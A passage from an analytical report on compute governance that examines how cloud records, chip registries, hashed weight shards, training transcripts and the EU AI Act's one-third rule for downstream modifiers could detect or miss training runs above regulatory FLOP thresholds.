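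The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, since many small jobs can add up to one large model. For a threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. They accept false alarms at this stage because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection. They also argue that a customer can add activity to a job but cannot reduce the compute, rate or bandwidth that training needs. This argument is convincing for total compute but less so for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less bandwidth.

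#### Adding up successive jobs

The other algorithm takes all of one customer's jobs that could be training and looks for sets of jobs that ran one after another. It adds up the operations in each set and divides the sum by the combined duration to get an average rate. The customer goes on the inspection list if the sum reaches the legal threshold or the rate reaches a separate limit.

To set the rate limit, a regulator divides the legal threshold by the shortest training time it is willing to leave unexamined. For 10^26 FLOP and three years, or about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, the limit is

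R = 10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A developer that stays below this rate for 18 months can perform at most 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. This limit is easier to enforce than one on total compute because nobody has to work out which jobs belong to which model. Dividing a fast run into shorter jobs does not help the developer, since the average rate of a series of jobs cannot exceed the rate of the fastest one. Each provider can apply the limit without records from the others. The provider would then know that a customer is computing fast enough to deserve attention, but not how much compute the finished model received.

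Seferis and Fist's algorithm takes running or booked jobs as input, so providers would also have to keep records of finished jobs for the sum to reach back far enough. The sum also combines compute from different models, so a customer that trains five models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each would reach 10^26 FLOP. Under the scheme Heim and colleagues describe, such a customer could tell its provider that it trained several smaller models, and the provider would check this against the usage data.

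#### Adding up parallel jobs

When jobs run at the same time, the algorithm adds their rates. Two jobs that each perform 8 × 10^17 operations per second are below the limit separately, but their combined rate of 1.6 × 10^18 exceeds it. To avoid treating a company's unrelated projects as one model, the algorithm combines only jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data with each other. Seferis and Fist would base this amount on the size of a frontier model multiplied by the expected number of updates during training, then lower it by a few orders of magnitude for safety. A last step adds up mixtures of successive and parallel jobs in the same way.

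This works only if the provider knows that the jobs have a common owner. The algorithm as written starts with one customer's identity and examines that customer's jobs. If two legally separate companies train parts of one model, a regulator would have to first establish that the companies are connected, or search for data exchanges between all customers.

Seferis and Fist reason from their assumptions and did not test the algorithms on real workloads. They note that some cloud companies have published data sets of past jobs, but that these do not represent frontier training. They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", but without such tests their work supports feasibility better than practicality, which depends heavily on the number of false alarms.

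### How many ordinary customers the limit would catch

About 1,070 H100 chips running at peak speed perform 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, reaching that rate takes about 2,670 chips. Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a run of that size is far above the limit on either measure. However, a customer can need a thousand chips for many reasons.

The sorting algorithm uses "theoretical" operations, which suggests that the lower figure applies and that idle time makes no difference. The table shows what would then happen to five invented customers, all using H100s. Rates are in units of 10^18 FLOP per second, and both rates and totals assume peak speed.

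| Customer | Chips and time | Rate | Total FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer training one model in four successive jobs | 4,000 for 80 days per job | 4.0 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Inspection, on both rate and total |
| Company running a finished chatbot | 1,500 for a year | 1.5 | 4.7 × 10^25 | Inspection, on rate |
| Weather service running one simulation | 2,000 for 12 hours | 2.0 | 8.5 × 10^22 | Inspection, on rate |
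| University training a small model | 256 for 60 days | 0.25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Potentially training, but no inspection |
| Company with two jobs at the same time | 800 each for a year | 0.8 each | 5.0 × 10^25 together | Inspection only if the jobs exchange enough data |

Only the developer in the top row is training anything close to the threshold, and at 40% utilisation even its real total would be 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The weather service would be listed after using less than a thousandth of the threshold, because the rate test has no minimum duration.

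Seferis and Fist do not estimate how many customers their method would flag. They expect the burden of false alarms to be modest because few companies can pay for frontier training, but the rate limit applies to any customer with at least about a fifteenth of the chips that Meta used. Each customer flagged on rate alone must have at least 1,070 chips, so a provider with a million H100s could have no more than about 935 such customers at any moment. The real number would be lower, since large customers rent many more chips and smaller ones occupy part of the fleet. The number flagged over a whole year could be higher because short bookings also count.

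A regulator may be able to manage a few hundred inspections if most are just a short questionnaire, but the burden grows quickly as the threshold falls. To cover the EU's 10^25 FLOP with the same three-year margin, the limit has to fall to about 107 H100s, which raises the ceiling for the same provider to about 9,350 customers. A regulator that kept the American limit would miss many training runs above the European threshold, since a developer computing just below that limit passes 10^25 FLOP in under four months.

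Because algorithms also improve, Seferis and Fist would revise the thresholds regularly. At the threefold yearly improvement they cite, the limit would drop from 1,070 H100s to about 360 after one year and 120 after two. As chips get faster, a customer would also need fewer of them to reach the same rate.

A regulator could remove some false alarms by ignoring the rate until a customer's jobs also add up to 10^24 FLOP, which takes 11 days at the limit. This would clear the weather service but not the chatbot company, which uses its chips all year. Companies that only run models would probably make up much of the remaining list. Generating text often leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory, so a service can rent far more theoretical speed than it uses. Suppose the chatbot's model has 70 billion parameters and uses 5% of the chips' peak speed. At two operations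 per parameter per token, 1,070 chips would generate about 380,000 tokens per second, or 33 billion a day, which is enough for a substantial business that does no training.

Measuring utilisation would rule out many of these companies, but a limit on measured operations would also allow a developer at 40% utilisation to use 2,670 chips. Providers could instead try to distinguish training from inference by how the machines communicate, which Heim and colleagues expect to work for large jobs. However, excluding every inference job would be a mistake under the EU's main threshold, because a job that generates private synthetic data can belong in the total even if it looks exactly like a chatbot service.

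### When the pieces hardly communicate

The test for parallel jobs depends on how much data the copies of a model need to exchange. In ordinary data-parallel training, the copies combine their updates after every step, and each exchange is about as large as the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, so each copy would send about 810 petabytes over a million training steps. That much traffic between two cloud companies would be hard to overlook.

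In low-communication training, each group of chips trains alone for many steps and then shares the combined result of those steps, so the groups exchange data less often. Their copies of the model diverge slightly between exchanges, and the method has to correct for this when it merges them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that such methods often need about 500 times less synchronisation, which could make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

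In the example, a 500-fold reduction leaves 1.6 petabytes. If the regulator had set the data limit at a thousandth of normal traffic, or 810 terabytes, the two jobs would still exceed it, but only by a factor of two. Seferis and Fist are right that even a reduction of 1,000 times or more leaves a large amount of data. They add that the exchanges come at regular intervals and that a training job normally has no reason to send anything to the outside world.

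A regulator cannot keep lowering the limit as methods improve, because customers move data between companies for ordinary reasons. A limit of 8 terabytes would catch anyone who copied the training text for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 60 terabytes, from one provider to another. Training across several sites is not unusual either. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, and Kryś and colleagues expect power shortages to make this more common. Traffic between sites is a reason to combine two records, but it is weak evidence that the developer has something to hide.

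Kryś and colleagues call training across several locations distributed when a central organisation coordinates it, as OpenAI and Google do, and decentralised when volunteers or many separate owners contribute chips without a central coordinator. Developers have already used distributed training for frontier models, though they have not said how far apart their data centres were. Presumably the connections between these data centres are much faster than the public internet, and in each case one company knows the total compute.

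Training runs over the internet were much smaller when Kryś and colleagues surveyed them in July 2025. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips in different continents. The chips training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 600 times less than Llama 3.1 405B took and 1,700 times less than the American threshold. These models also scored below conventionally trained ones of similar size. It was unclear how much the training method caused the lower scores, since the developers had mainly wanted to show that such training was possible.

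The gap may well have narrowed since. Seferis and Fist relied on experiments with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and only four groups of eight chips, while the 2025 survey describes models at least ten times larger. Start-ups in the field had raised around $145 million by then and hoped to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of 2025. Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expected the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, because those companies have far more chips and can adopt any useful new method. A party splitting a run among cloud providers would have better hardware than a network of volunteers, so the size of volunteer projects is only a rough guide to what it could train.

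Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails when training involves almost no communication. Some researchers have trained the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and joined them with a short final stage of training. The separate jobs then have no regular traffic that would link them. If the parts can be small, each job may also fall below the rate limit, which makes detection even harder. Seferis and Fist point out that nobody had shown this to work for frontier models, whose developers trained all the experts together.

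A regulator could add up all of a customer's simultaneous jobs, whether or not they exchange data. This would restore the total for any customer whom every provider can identify, but a company with three unrelated teams on 400 chips each would then exceed the rate limit. It would also miss parts trained by separate legal entities or on chips outside any cloud. Seferis and Fist suggest that governments follow the research closely, and say that hardware attestation may become necessary if such methods succeed. Launch attestation would not be enough, because it does not normally identify the weights a job starts from.

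## Chips that keep no records and chips that are only sampled

Cloud companies can report only the computing they sell. A developer that rents part of its computing may do the rest on its own machines, or on those of a partner or a foreign company that reports to nobody. A participating chip is one whose use a reporting or monitoring scheme records. The total from participating chips is a lower bound on a model's compute, because work on other chips can only add to it. If the records show 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a model, the true total could be that or ten times as much.

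### Which chips fall outside

Older chips are the hardest to monitor. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme in which chips log their own activity, but noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs. Governments might be unable to upgrade those chips or even find them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, sees the same problem with newer proposals and expects it to last as long as today's chips remain useful.

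Shavit's scheme would deliberately leave out gaming cards and other consumer hardware, because monitoring them would mean policing what people do on their personal computers. It would also exempt some chips for teaching and small research projects. Chips used for other scientific work, such as climate modelling, would be exempt until inspectors can reliably tell that work from AI training.

A country outside an international agreement can use its chips as it likes or rent them to a developer in a member country, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Smuggled chips drop out of the records when their last declared owner passes them on.

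Many rules also apply only to clusters above a certain size. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The 2025 draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman examines, would require reports on clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s.

Neither Shavit nor Rahman estimates how many chips belong to each of these groups. Baker and colleagues cite shipment figures that give a sense of scale, although they are for 2023 and 2024. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Another source estimated that it shipped half a million H100s that year and forecast 1.5 to 2 million for 2024. One per cent of that forecast would be 15,000 to 20,000 chips, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A scheme that covered 99% of chips could therefore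 still miss enough for a very large training run.

### What an inventory adds

Although a chip without records leaves no trace of what it did, the number of such chips limits how much they could have done together:

recorded compute ≤ total compute ≤ recorded compute + M × P × U × t

Here M is the number of chips without usage records, P their peak speed, U the highest plausible utilisation and t the time they were available. To find M, a regulator takes the number of chips that factories have made and subtracts those that participate and those that owners have verifiably scrapped.

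Suppose factories have made a million H100s, of which 930,000 participate, and owners have scrapped 50,000. That leaves 20,000 missing. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, one H100 performs about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so the missing chips could perform 3.7 × 10^26. For the model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on record, the upper bound is then 4.1 × 10^26, far above the American threshold of 10^26. To be sure that the model did not reach that threshold within the year, the regulator would have to reduce the missing chips to about 3,200, or 0.3% of the total made. For a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP on record and the EU's threshold of 10^25, the limit would be about 320 chips.

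But the same missing chips cannot push every model over the threshold. A model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on record needs another 6 × 10^25 to reach 10^26, and 20,000 chips could supply that for at most six such models in a year. An inventory therefore puts an upper bound on the total amount of hidden training but does not identify who did it.

Shavit would start the inventory at the factories. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer, which efficient AI chips require. Inspectors would count the output there and follow it through cutting and packaging, and the last holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. A directory would list each chip's serial number and final owner, and owners would have to update the entry when they resold or damaged a chip.

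Baker and colleagues propose checking the owners and locations of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps using cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Continuing the checks until destruction matters because an owner could falsely report a chip as scrapped, which would remove it from M while it kept working. Chips already in use are harder to track, but Baker and colleagues think inspectors could locate many of them retroactively.

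Rahman favours a registry combined with location checks. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a correct reply after two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Many registered chips going silent at once would itself be a warning. Current chips lack this function, and owners can add it later only if the chip already has suitable firmware (its built-in control software).

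Since a registry does not record what chips do, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known clusters did no undeclared work, and that no unknown clusters exist. Small gaps in several of these checks can add up. A developer might do some undeclared training in a known data centre and some in an unknown one, with neither amount large enough to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin against this, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

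### Fingerprints on chips and transcripts of training

Much of the later work on checking training at the chip level builds on Shavit's design. The design combines the directory of owners with fingerprints that the chips save and transcripts that the developer keeps.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds only part of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and copies the shard. The developer stores the copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, a short cryptographic fingerprint, and saves it on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The hash does not reveal the weights. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so if an inspector later asks for the shard, the developer has to produce the original.

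A shard alone doesn't show how much training came before it, so the developer must keep a training transcript for every run, with the data in the order it was used, the settings and regular checkpoints. An inspector can take one checkpoint, repeat the training steps up to the next one and compare the results. Hardware noise normally causes small differences, but a large one suggests that the transcript is false. If the transcript passes this check and the training it records produces the shard on the chip, the inspector can use the transcript to calculate the model's training compute. To protect trade secrets, this work takes place on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

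Inspectors also have to examine some of the chips physically. They compare the serial number with the directory, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit considers this necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its protections, though in most cases doing so visibly damages the chip.

The design should expose parallel training even when the groups exchange little data. This is an advantage over the methods for cloud records, which link parallel jobs by the data they exchange. In low-communication training, each merge changes the weights in a way that training on one group's data could not. A transcript that left out the other groups should therefore fail when an inspector repeats a stretch of training that includes a merge.

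### Transcripts that begin with a trained model

Transcripts alone would not prevent compute structuring. Shavit points out that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the previous one. Inspectors could reproduce every step, but each transcript would show only its share of the compute. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) mentions the extreme case, in which a developer could declare that the finished model was the starting point.

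Shavit's remedy is to make every run start from random weights that the developer generates with a public algorithm and a short number, called a seed. An inspector can run the algorithm with the same seed and check that it produces the same weights. Trained weights would fail this test because almost certainly no seed produces them. Choi and colleagues also make the seed depend on a hash of the training data. Changing one bit of the data then changes the starting weights and the order in which the model must see the data, which makes it much harder to invent a second training history that leads to the same model.

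However, requiring every run to begin from a seed would forbid much ordinary work, such as resuming an interrupted run or building on a released model. The alternative is to accept a trained starting point only if it comes with the transcript of the run that produced it and the transcripts of all earlier runs, back to one that began from a seed.

This chain lets an inspector carry a compute count from one stage of training to the next. For the model trained in four stages of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, the last transcript accounts for only a quarter of the compute. But the hash of the fourth stage's starting weights matches the hash of the third stage's final weights, and the same kind of match links the third stage to the second and the second to the first. The inspector can therefore add the four amounts, which total 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the first transcript is missing, the inspector can establish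 only 2.85 × 10^25 FLOP, but knows that the true figure is higher because the second stage did not start from random weights.

Some newer methods already record the information such a chain needs. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes one hash for the start of each run and another for its end, which could connect a fine-tuned model to the model it came from. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assumes that the verifier has the complete starting state of the run, including the optimiser state. If this state comes from an earlier run, the certificate covers only the training after that point, and the earlier run needs its own certificate.

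### The odds of inspecting the right chip

Inspectors do not have to find every chip that took part in a run. One is enough, because its saved hash obliges the developer to produce a transcript. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips took part and inspectors pick 300 at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of missing, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If the developer moves nine tenths of the work to unrecorded chips, only 100 of the 100,000 chips in the directory take part. The chance then falls to

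1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

It would take about 3,000 inspections to get back to 95%. If the developer moved all the work, no number of inspections would help.

These figures assume that every chip in the run has saved a hash. In Shavit's example, each chip saves one every ten days on average, so a chip that works on the run for 30 days has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95%, of saving at least one. Accounting for the chips that save none lowers the chance of a hit only slightly, from 95% to 94%.

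Shavit's general formula gives the number of chips s to inspect in each period of Tm days:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

Here p is the desired chance of a hit, H the compute of the run, a the number of operations one chip performs per day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips in the directory and f the number of hashes a chip saves per day. The run needs H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the share of all chips that take part.

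Small runs are harder to find because they need fewer chips. Shavit calculates that, with ten million H100s in the directory, a 90% chance of finding the run would require about 6,000 chip inspections a year for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and about 77,000 for one of 10^25 FLOP. If the chips were three times as fast, the smaller run would require 232,000. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

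A hash from early in a run does not show a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the threshold. The formula's odds therefore hold only for runs of at least 2H. A regulator that wants them to hold for runs of 10^26 FLOP must set H at 5 × 10^25, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

#### More chips for less time

A developer might hope to escape by spreading a run over more chips, so that many of them finish their part before they save a hash. Shavit proved that this does not lower the odds of detection. If each chip works for t days, the run needs H/(at) chips, and each of them saves at least one hash with probability 1 − e^(−ft). The chance that a randomly picked chip provides evidence is

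q(t) = (H/(aC)) × (1 − e^(−ft))/t

As t gets smaller, 1 − e^(−ft) shrinks more slowly than t, so q(t) rises. The run takes the same number of chip-days however many chips share it, and the chips save the same number of hashes on average. With more chips, fewer of these hashes end up on the same chip, so more chips carry evidence.

The table applies this to a run of 30,000 chip-days, with 100,000 chips in the directory, 300 inspections and one hash every ten days.

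| Chips in the run | Days per chip | Share of all chips with evidence | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.95% | 94.3% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 1.90% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 2.59% | 99.96% |

Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a developer avoid detection. Each round of inspections is less likely to find one of the chips, but a longer run goes through more rounds. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to a hundred times its original length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, as long as the inspections continue and chips save hashes often enough. Stretching a run is much less effective against this scheme than against annual or quarterly reports.

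The theorem assumes that inspectors can pick any of the chips involved. It applies to a developer that spreads a run over more chips in the directory, but not to one that moves the run to chips outside it. The calculation in which the odds fell to 26% is therefore consistent with the theorem.

Inspectors must also cover all the owners. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 chips each contribute 100 chips to a shared run. Inspecting 300 chips at one company gives a 26% chance of finding one of the contributed chips, while inspecting 300 at each of the ten gives a 95% chance. Shavit suggests that an international inspectorate treat all owners as one, but expects this to be feasible only for the largest runs because of the number of inspections required.

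### What researchers have built since 2023

Shavit left the reliable checking of transcripts as an open problem. Choi and colleagues made a first attempt with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and with published checkpoints of models of up to a billion. Their main test relies on the fact that a model temporarily memorises what it has just read. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, they define

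memorisation(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d

This value jumps right after the model trains on d, then gradually declines. If a transcript lists d just before a checkpoint but the jump is absent there, the transcript is suspect. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

The test cannot reveal training on data that the transcript leaves out, because the inspector does not know which data to try. To detect such training, the inspector has to repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues admit that small additions can go undetected, which is a serious weakness when looking for a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour) but less serious for a compute threshold, where only large omissions matter. If half of the transcript's segments contain unreported training, repeating ten at random finds at least one with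 a probability of 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. A bigger limitation for current models is that the protocol does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody can fix that data in advance.

Later work has mainly tried to make the repetition more exact or reduce the computation it needs. Two runs that start from different random weights end with different, equally valid models, so *SciCheck* (2026) repeats only short stretches from a fixed starting state. Even then, rounding can differ between machines. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact repetition is difficult when developers have optimised training for speed, so it tolerates such differences up to a limit found by experiment.

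In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) instead eliminated the differences by training a 1.6-billion-parameter model with arithmetic that rounds identically on several kinds of chip, though this slowed training somewhat. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. No single auditor could repeat the whole run this way, so many auditors would have to share the work.

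Liu and Sharma's method burdens the developer less. It saves a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random selection of updates. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The fast version assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a small program running on its own machine, which is a strong assumption if the developer wants to cheat.

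These are all advances, but Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest of the models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, still classed proof of training as needing research and development.

A regulator also has to check chips that supposedly did something other than training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector can reproduce a finished model's output exactly on Nvidia chips if the software avoids one type of operation and the operator records details such as the chip type and the exact weights. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check enough samples, however large the service. This would make it harder to pass off training as a chatbot service, a deception that cloud records cannot reliably rule out. The check confirms that the declared work took place but doesn't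 rule out that the chips also did other work.

Baker and colleagues propose looking for undeclared work by comparing what the developer declares with physical measurements such as power consumption. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of the chips' activity, the developer has to explain the rest. But a small measurement error could hide a large training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so an error of 5% corresponds to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's main threshold. A direct count would be better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for an extra processor in a tamper-proof case that would track FLOP and avoid counting any twice.

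Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips are good enough for a count that developers have reason to falsify. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD protective technologies. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical methods until researchers have developed them and tried to break them much more thoroughly. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need less preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work.

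### Training below the registration limit

Rahman concludes from a computer model that a determined developer could exceed all the existing compute thresholds by spreading a training run over many sites, each too small for any proposed registration rule to cover. Rahman then rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and other private groups, how well against governments, and how much they would burden everyone else.

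| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
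| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry is especially useful here because training across many small sites is less efficient than training in one place, so the developer needs more chips for the same result and has to keep more of them out of the registry. A registry becomes less useful as newer training methods allow different types of chip to work together, because a developer can then supplement registered chips with older ones that no registry covers.

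Existing and proposed rules define a cluster only by its speed, but memory determines how large a model a site can hold, and two clusters of equal speed can differ threefold in memory. Rahman would therefore add a memory limit, requiring registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). By the paper's estimate, this would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP by about half. The developer would also need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to expose the training.

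Every site needs people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might report it. Rahman wants a programme that rewards reports of unauthorised training, modelled on that of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill to create a similar programme for violations of chip export rules. Such schemes are weaker against governments, because insiders abroad are hard to reach and protect. They could also become weaker in general if developers need fewer people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, but expect that AI may reduce the number needed.

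Rahman cites the visits that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent for inspections at short notice. Finding one site could expose the rest, but some methods let training continue after several sites are lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once. Investigators could also trace purchase records, since equipment on this scale costs millions or billions of dollars.

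How urgent this is depends on a model that extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind it. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of the American threshold. Rahman estimated efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied those estimates to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman describes the general finding as robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain. The resulting models could also be better or worse than predicted.

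Some of the assumptions also favour the developer. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good training data, that all sites finish their work on time, and that the developer is willing to train for about two years. The two-year figure comes from the formula for the longest useful run, assuming the much slower progress that a strict international agreement would bring. Rahman reports that six months would still be enough to exceed the thresholds. The ratings in the table are Rahman's judgements, and nobody has yet tested the registry, the memory limit or the inspections against a real attempt to hide a training run.

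## Further training by successive developers

A developer can publish a model's weights or license them to another company, which can then continue the training. Several companies may each supply part of the finished model's training compute, with none using enough to reach a threshold. A company that further trains a model first developed by someone else is called a downstream modifier, or modifier.

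Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. Modifier A trains the model with another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the result. Modifier B does the same to A's model, and modifier C to B's. C's model has received a total of 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's main threshold of 10^25, although no company used more than 9 × 10^24. The four companies need not have planned this, since each modifier may have just downloaded the best model it could find and improved it.

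### The one-third rule

Most of the AI Act's duties on models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

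The limit is a share of the original training compute because the compute needed to train on a given amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A third of the original compute is therefore enough to train on about a third as much text, whatever the model's size. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could use more than 10^25 FLOP on that model, enough to pass the EU's main threshold on its own, and stay below the limit.

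If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a fixed figure instead of a share of that compute. This figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not. In the example, a third of the base model's compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so A stays just below the limit if it knows the base model's total. If A cannot estimate that total, its limit is about 90 times lower and it becomes a provider. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out how much compute went into a model before they train it further.

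A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission expects that few modifiers reach the limit today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Which model is the original?

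The guidelines do not define "the original model" for a chain of modifiers, and their rules on modification do not mention chains. If developer A modifies a base model and developer B then trains A's version further, the original model could be either the base model or A's version.

One argument for the base model is that, under the guidelines, the modifier is expected to get the compute figure from the original model's provider. A stayed below the limit and so did not become a provider, which leaves only the base developer to supply the figure. But the test is about how much a modification changes a model, and the model B changes is A's. Using A's model seems the more natural reading, but the text supports either.

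The table applies both readings to the example, along with a stricter rule that would add up all modifications so far. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Modifier | Own compute | Model's total | A third of the base model | A third of the latest model | All modifications so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| B | 2.9 | 14.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.7 |

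No modifier becomes a provider on either reading. If successive modifications were added together, B would exceed the limit, because 5.8 is more than 3.0. But the Commission's criterion is based on the compute used for "the modification", and nothing in the guidelines requires B to include A's compute.

Which model counts as the original matters more in a long chain. If the limit is a third of the latest model's compute, it grows with every step. Starting from a base model of 10^24 FLOP, nine successive modifiers could take the total past 10^25 FLOP without any of them exceeding the limit. If the limit stays at a third of the base model's compute, it would take 28 modifiers, though the total is uncapped under either reading.

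It is also unclear whether the compute is added together when one modifier trains the same model twice, using 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP each time. The Commission would probably combine the two rounds, because counting them separately would make the limit almost meaningless. But its explicit rule that later training belongs to the same model covers only the provider's own training, and a modifier below the limit is not a provider.

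If the base developer does all the training itself, however, the later training belongs to the same model. The developer then has to count all 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP and notify the Commission once it knows that the total will pass 10^25. The same applies if A, B and C work on its behalf. Whether they do has to be assessed case by case, and the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor. For instance, if a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, the original developer may keep control of the weights throughout. Cases are hard to decide when the weights change hands and no contract between the companies shows a common plan.

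### When a modifier knows that the total passes 10^25

An earlier draft of the guidelines, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), would have covered the chain at its first step. It treated a modifier as the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original compute and the modifier's own added up to more than 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. This applied even if the original model posed no systemic risk. In the example, A's total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, so A would have had to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks.

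The Commission reasoned that nobody else would have assessed those risks. The base developer had no duty to assess them because its own model was below the threshold. This reasoning still seems sound, but the July guidelines' rules on modifiers do not include the condition.

The July guidelines still require a provider to count the compute behind any weights it builds on. If A had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the one-third rule would have made it a provider, and it would have had to add the base model's 9 × 10^24 and report 1.21 × 10^25. With 2.9 × 10^24, A is not a provider and has nothing to report, although the total is still 1.19 × 10^25. Whether anyone has to examine the model for systemic risk therefore depends on a difference of less than 2% in its total compute.

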